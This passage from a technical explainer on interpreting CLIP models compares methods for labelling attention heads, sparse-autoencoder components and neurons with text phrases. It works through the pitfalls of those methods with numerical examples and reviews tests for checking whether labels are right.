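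Suppose a head's contributions for images of a red, a blue and a grey car have dot products of 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01 with "image with a red color", and 0.10 each with "a photo of a car". The algorithm picks the colour phrase because its values vary across the three images, while those of the car phrase are higher but constant.

Gandelsman and colleagues used 60 phrases to describe each head. They replaced each head's contribution with the part that its phrases could express, and everything outside the last four attention layers with its average. ViT-L/14 still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the intact model, so the phrases cover most of what the heads contribute to classification. This doesn't show that each phrase describes its head well, because 60 directions can cover a space well even if some of their names are odd.

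Some heads have a clear theme. One head's first five phrases are a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Another head's phrases include Samoa, the letter K, the Colorado Rockies and "urban nostalgia". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a head with no clear theme may have no single role, that the pool of candidate phrases may lack the right ones, or that several heads may work together.

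The pool also affects which themes appear. ChatGPT wrote the pool's 3,498 sentences, and after seeing the first results, the team asked for more sentences about patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. A head that responds to writing can get five letters as its first five phrases only if the pool contains many letters.

Later work automated and extended the procedure. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) used ChatGPT to name the shared property of each head, except for five that were named by hand and served as examples. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* applies the idea to vision transformers without a text encoder by learning a linear map from their contributions into CLIP's space.

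### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their labels on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds against matching and mismatched backgrounds. They read the phrases for each head, marked the heads that seemed to represent places, and replaced those heads' contributions with their averages. If the labels were right, this should have made CLIP rely less on the background. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result.

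| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The paper's headline gain is 25.2 points for ViT-L/14, but removing random heads gained 10 points in the best of five trials. The lead over random removal is therefore 15.2 points for ViT-L/14, and it is 5 to 6 points for the other two models. Using the best trial favours the random heads, so the lead is good evidence that the location labels were useful as a group. The comparison doesn't test individual labels, and the largest model still got more than half of its worst group wrong.

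### One label from the strongest images

Dreyer and colleagues name a sparse-autoencoder component by looking at the images that activate it most. They embed these images with MobileCLIP-S2, a separate CLIP model, and average the embeddings to get $\bar x_j$. Each candidate label *t* then gets the score

$$s_j(t)=\cos(\bar x_j,t)-\cos(\bar x_j,t_{\text{empty}})$$

where $t_{\text{empty}}$ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The component gets the label with the highest score. The candidates are the class names of the full ImageNet collection, known as ImageNet-21k.

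Subtracting the cosine with the empty prompt doesn't change which label scores highest for a given component, because the same amount is subtracted for every label, but it makes scores comparable across components. Suppose the strongest images of one component show lighthouses and have a cosine of 0.27 with "lighthouse" and 0.15 with the empty prompt. Another component's images have a cosine of 0.25 with their best label and 0.23 with the empty prompt. The two labels look about equally good before the subtraction, but they score 0.12 and 0.02 after it, so the second label fits its images barely better than the empty prompt does. A negative score means that the empty prompt fits better than the label.

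Dreyer and colleagues used low scores to find strongly active components that the list doesn't cover, including ones for clip art, video game scenes and US states.

They also measured how varied the components are by counting distinct labels. The autoencoder's components had 5,363, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which embeddings vary most. The comparison is uneven because principal component analysis can't produce more directions than an embedding has entries, roughly a thousand in these models. The count also includes wrong labels.

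TextSpan compares phrases with what a head adds to the embedding, while Dreyer and colleagues compare phrases with whole images. Their labels can therefore reflect other features shared by the images that activate a component most strongly.

### Logit Lens

Logit Lens needs no images. It passes a component's own vector through CLIP's final rescaling and projection, as if the image contained nothing else, and computes the cosine between the result $u_j$ and a phrase. Each component and phrase therefore get one score, which is the same for every image. For example, a lighthouse component gets the same score whether a lighthouse fills the picture or stands on the horizon, even though the two images activate it by very different amounts.

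Logit Lens also ignores the other components. Suppose an image embedding consists of one component whose cosine with the phrase is 0.3, so the image scores 0.3. Adding a second component of the same length and direction leaves the score at 0.3, because cosine depends only on direction. Adding a component of the same length at a right angle to the first, whose cosine with the phrase is only 0.2, raises the score to (0.3 + 0.2)/√2 ≈ 0.35. Logit Lens ranks the first addition higher, even though only the second raises the score.

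Dreyer and colleagues compared Logit Lens with their relevance score, the activation times the gradient. They ran the deletion test described in the ImageNet audit and an insertion test, which starts with every activation at zero and restores them in order of rank. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

The relevance score did better than Logit Lens in both the deletion and insertion tests. Multiplying Logit Lens by the activation made it about as good as the relevance score at deletion, but it often remained worse at insertion. This fits the example above, because the first few components restored make up most of the embedding and affect each other strongly. Averaging the gradient over ten steps takes more compute, but it generally did best when many components were deleted.

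The ranking of the methods depended on the choice of reference images. To rank components for a whole class, Dreyer and colleagues averaged relevance over 50 images of that class. When they used 500 random images instead, every method that uses reference images did much worse, and Logit Lens came out best because it doesn't use them. If the random images are spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they include on average one image for every two classes. A lighthouse component is then inactive in nearly all the images, so its average relevance is close to zero.

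The relevance score is also limited because it treats the phrase as a single vector. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2025) argue that scores for individual features give limited insight into CLIP, whose output depends on how features of the caption and the image interact. Their method attributes the similarity to pairs of caption parts and image regions. Using it, they found that CLIP matches words to objects, though how well it does so varies greatly by type of object.

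### Cats in cartons and the elephant tree

A neuron that responds to cartons can get the label "cat" if its strongest images show cats sitting in cartons. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, some of whom also worked on the ImageNet audit, try to prevent this with contrast images. For each of a neuron's strongest images, they find the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. If $p$ is the embedding of the strong image and $q$ that of its contrast image, both of length 1, they replace $p$ with

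$$p-\gamma\,(p\cdot q)\,q$$

and average the results, giving more weight to images with stronger activations. The number *γ* sets how much of the shared content to remove.

Let *c* be the direction for a carton and *f* the perpendicular direction for a cat. A cat in a carton might have the embedding 0.6*c* + 0.8*f*, so "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6. A contrast image of a cat alone has the embedding *f*. Subtracting this embedding with *γ* = 1 leaves 0.6*c*, so "carton" now scores higher than "cat".

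Bouanani and colleagues tested each label by having an image generator draw it and measuring how strongly the neuron responded, as a percentage of the neuron's highest activation on ImageNet's validation photographs. They labelled 200 units in each of four networks. When the candidate labels were the ImageNet-21k names, the average response was 35.7% for labels from the ordinary method and 40.9% for labels from the contrast method. The ordinary method labelled one component "spider", and the contrast method changed this to "spider web", which activated the component strongly.

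The contrast method can also remove too much. Subtracting other animals from the same habitat changed one component's correct label, "elephant", to "elephant tree", a plant. With *γ* = 0.5, the label became "African elephant". For skin lesions, the strong and contrast images had an average cosine of 0.96, so full subtraction also removed much of the useful content.

"Elephant tree" is also a compound-noun error like those in the ImageNet audit, since half the name matches the animal. The labelling model is itself a CLIP model, so it can make the same mistakes as the network it labels, as Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge for MobileCLIP-S2. If both models confuse the two meanings of "crane", the label will look right to anyone who reads only the word.

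### The right label may not be in the list

A method that picks the best match from a list of names will return one even when none fits. Bouanani and colleagues measured how much a longer list helps. They showed a vision-language model the images that activate each neuron most strongly, then added the names it suggested to the ImageNet-21k list. The average response to generated pictures, across five labelling methods and four networks, rose from 38.3% to 41.4%. Also showing the model contrast images raised the average to 42.3%.

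One neuron responds to natural scenery with several trees. With the first set of suggestions, its best label was "outdoor scene", with a response of 13%. The contrast images led to the suggestion "natural forest setting", which had a response of 25%. Only the contrast method at full strength chose this label, so a method may not choose a better label even when the list includes one.

Another option is to leave some neurons unnamed. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) proposes a similarity threshold for each layer and drops labels that score below it. This removes weak labels but keeps wrong ones that score high. A carton neuron would keep the label "cat", because its strongest images show cats.

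### Several concepts in one component

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, counted how many concepts one direction can represent. They took the matrix of class prompts used for zero-shot classification on ImageNet and split it into perpendicular directions by singular value decomposition. They tested each direction for 1,197 concepts, including objects, scenes, colours and textures, by projecting equal numbers of human-labelled images with and without the concept onto that direction. A concept counted as present if the projections separated the two groups with an average precision of at least 0.9, where guessing would give about 0.5.

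The average number of concepts per direction ranged from 3 in OpenAI's ResNet-50 to 16 in a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, and it was above 10 in most CLIP models. A method that assigns one label per direction would leave out most of these concepts.

Crabbé and colleagues infer that these directions combine many unrelated concepts from the fact that the dataset has no duplicates. But concepts can be related without being duplicates. The top three concepts for the most important direction in OpenAI's ResNet-101 were "moon bounce", "inflatable bounce game" and "ball pit", and for both of OpenAI's vision transformers they were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". Each set could reflect a single visual pattern. The counts are also for directions from the class prompts, so they don't show how many concepts a sparse-autoencoder component represents.

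The study also compared robust models, which keep more of their accuracy on five altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet, with non-robust ones. CLIP models trained on large web collections were robust and represented more concepts than versions fine-tuned or trained from scratch on ImageNet's labels. But some CLIP models trained only on ImageNet photographs with their original web titles and descriptions represented about as many concepts without being robust. Finding many concepts in a network is therefore not evidence that it will stay accurate on unfamiliar images.

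A component can also represent different concepts at different activation strengths. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes an earlier method that splits a neuron's activation range into five parts and explains each separately, because explanations based on the images that activate the neuron most strongly cover only the top of the range.

### Features that words don't fit

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, looked for features that respond mainly to images or mainly to text. For each image-caption pair, they computed the share of a feature's combined activation that came from the image, and they averaged this share over many pairs. They called a feature image-dominant if its average was more than one standard deviation above the mean of all features, text-dominant if it was more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal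 otherwise.

Most features were cross-modal, but the cut-offs largely ensure this. In a normal distribution, 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, however strongly the features favour one kind of input.

One image-dominant feature responded to repetitive patterns of many shapes and colours, and another to objects that were partly ocean blue. The captions that activated each feature had much less in common. For the blue feature, they included descriptions of a snowy trail, a red leather belt and a drum on a white background. A person can still describe such a feature from its images, but a search for the nearest text may return a poor label. The modality gap makes a poor label harder to notice, because even good labels have low cosine similarity to the feature.

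Yan and colleagues also set groups of features to zero and measured how well the remaining features predicted the gender of people in photographs. Removing the image-dominant features lowered the average probability of the original label from 0.834 to 0.785. Removing random features lowered it to 0.815, about two fifths of that drop, and removing the text-dominant features lowered it only to 0.828.

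### Testing a label

A good label should predict how a component responds to images that weren't used to choose it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which introduced the labelling method that Dreyer and colleagues follow, tests this with generated pictures of every label on the list. The score is 0 if pictures of the assigned label produce the component's weakest average response and 1 if they produce the strongest. The score can reveal that another label on the list would have been better, but not that a better label is missing from the list.

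Generated pictures can repeat the original problem, because an image generator may add a spider when someone asks for a spider web. Bouanani and colleagues measured how well a neuron's activation separates generated pictures of its label from 500 random MS-COCO photographs. With the ImageNet-21k names, the average AUROC was 0.81 for the ordinary labels and 0.87 for the contrast labels. But few random photographs contain spiders or webs, so a component for webs could score well under either label. As in the ImageNet audit, a stricter test needs distractors, in this case spiders without webs and webs without spiders.

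Their third test correlates a neuron's activations on real photographs with SigLIP's scores for the label. Linear Explanations, a different method, had an average correlation of 27.6%, compared with 24.2% for the contrast method. The test gives higher scores to methods that fit the neuron's whole activation range, as Linear Explanations does. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that one version of Linear Explanations also learns from SigLIP's scores, so SigLIP may have supplied both the training and test scores. Testing against human labels instead would avoid this overlap.

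Predicting a component's activations doesn't show how the component affects CLIP's output. Showing that requires changing the component while leaving the rest of the network alone. The deletion tests do this, but they evaluate the ranking of components, not the labels. To test the label "spider web", one could set the component to zero on new images and compare the scores for several phrases. If the label is right, the score for "spider web" should fall more than the score for "spider", and more than it falls when other components with similar activations are removed. The Waterbirds experiment and the silencing of heads that carry information about writing are tests of this kind on whole groups of heads, and both included random heads as a control.
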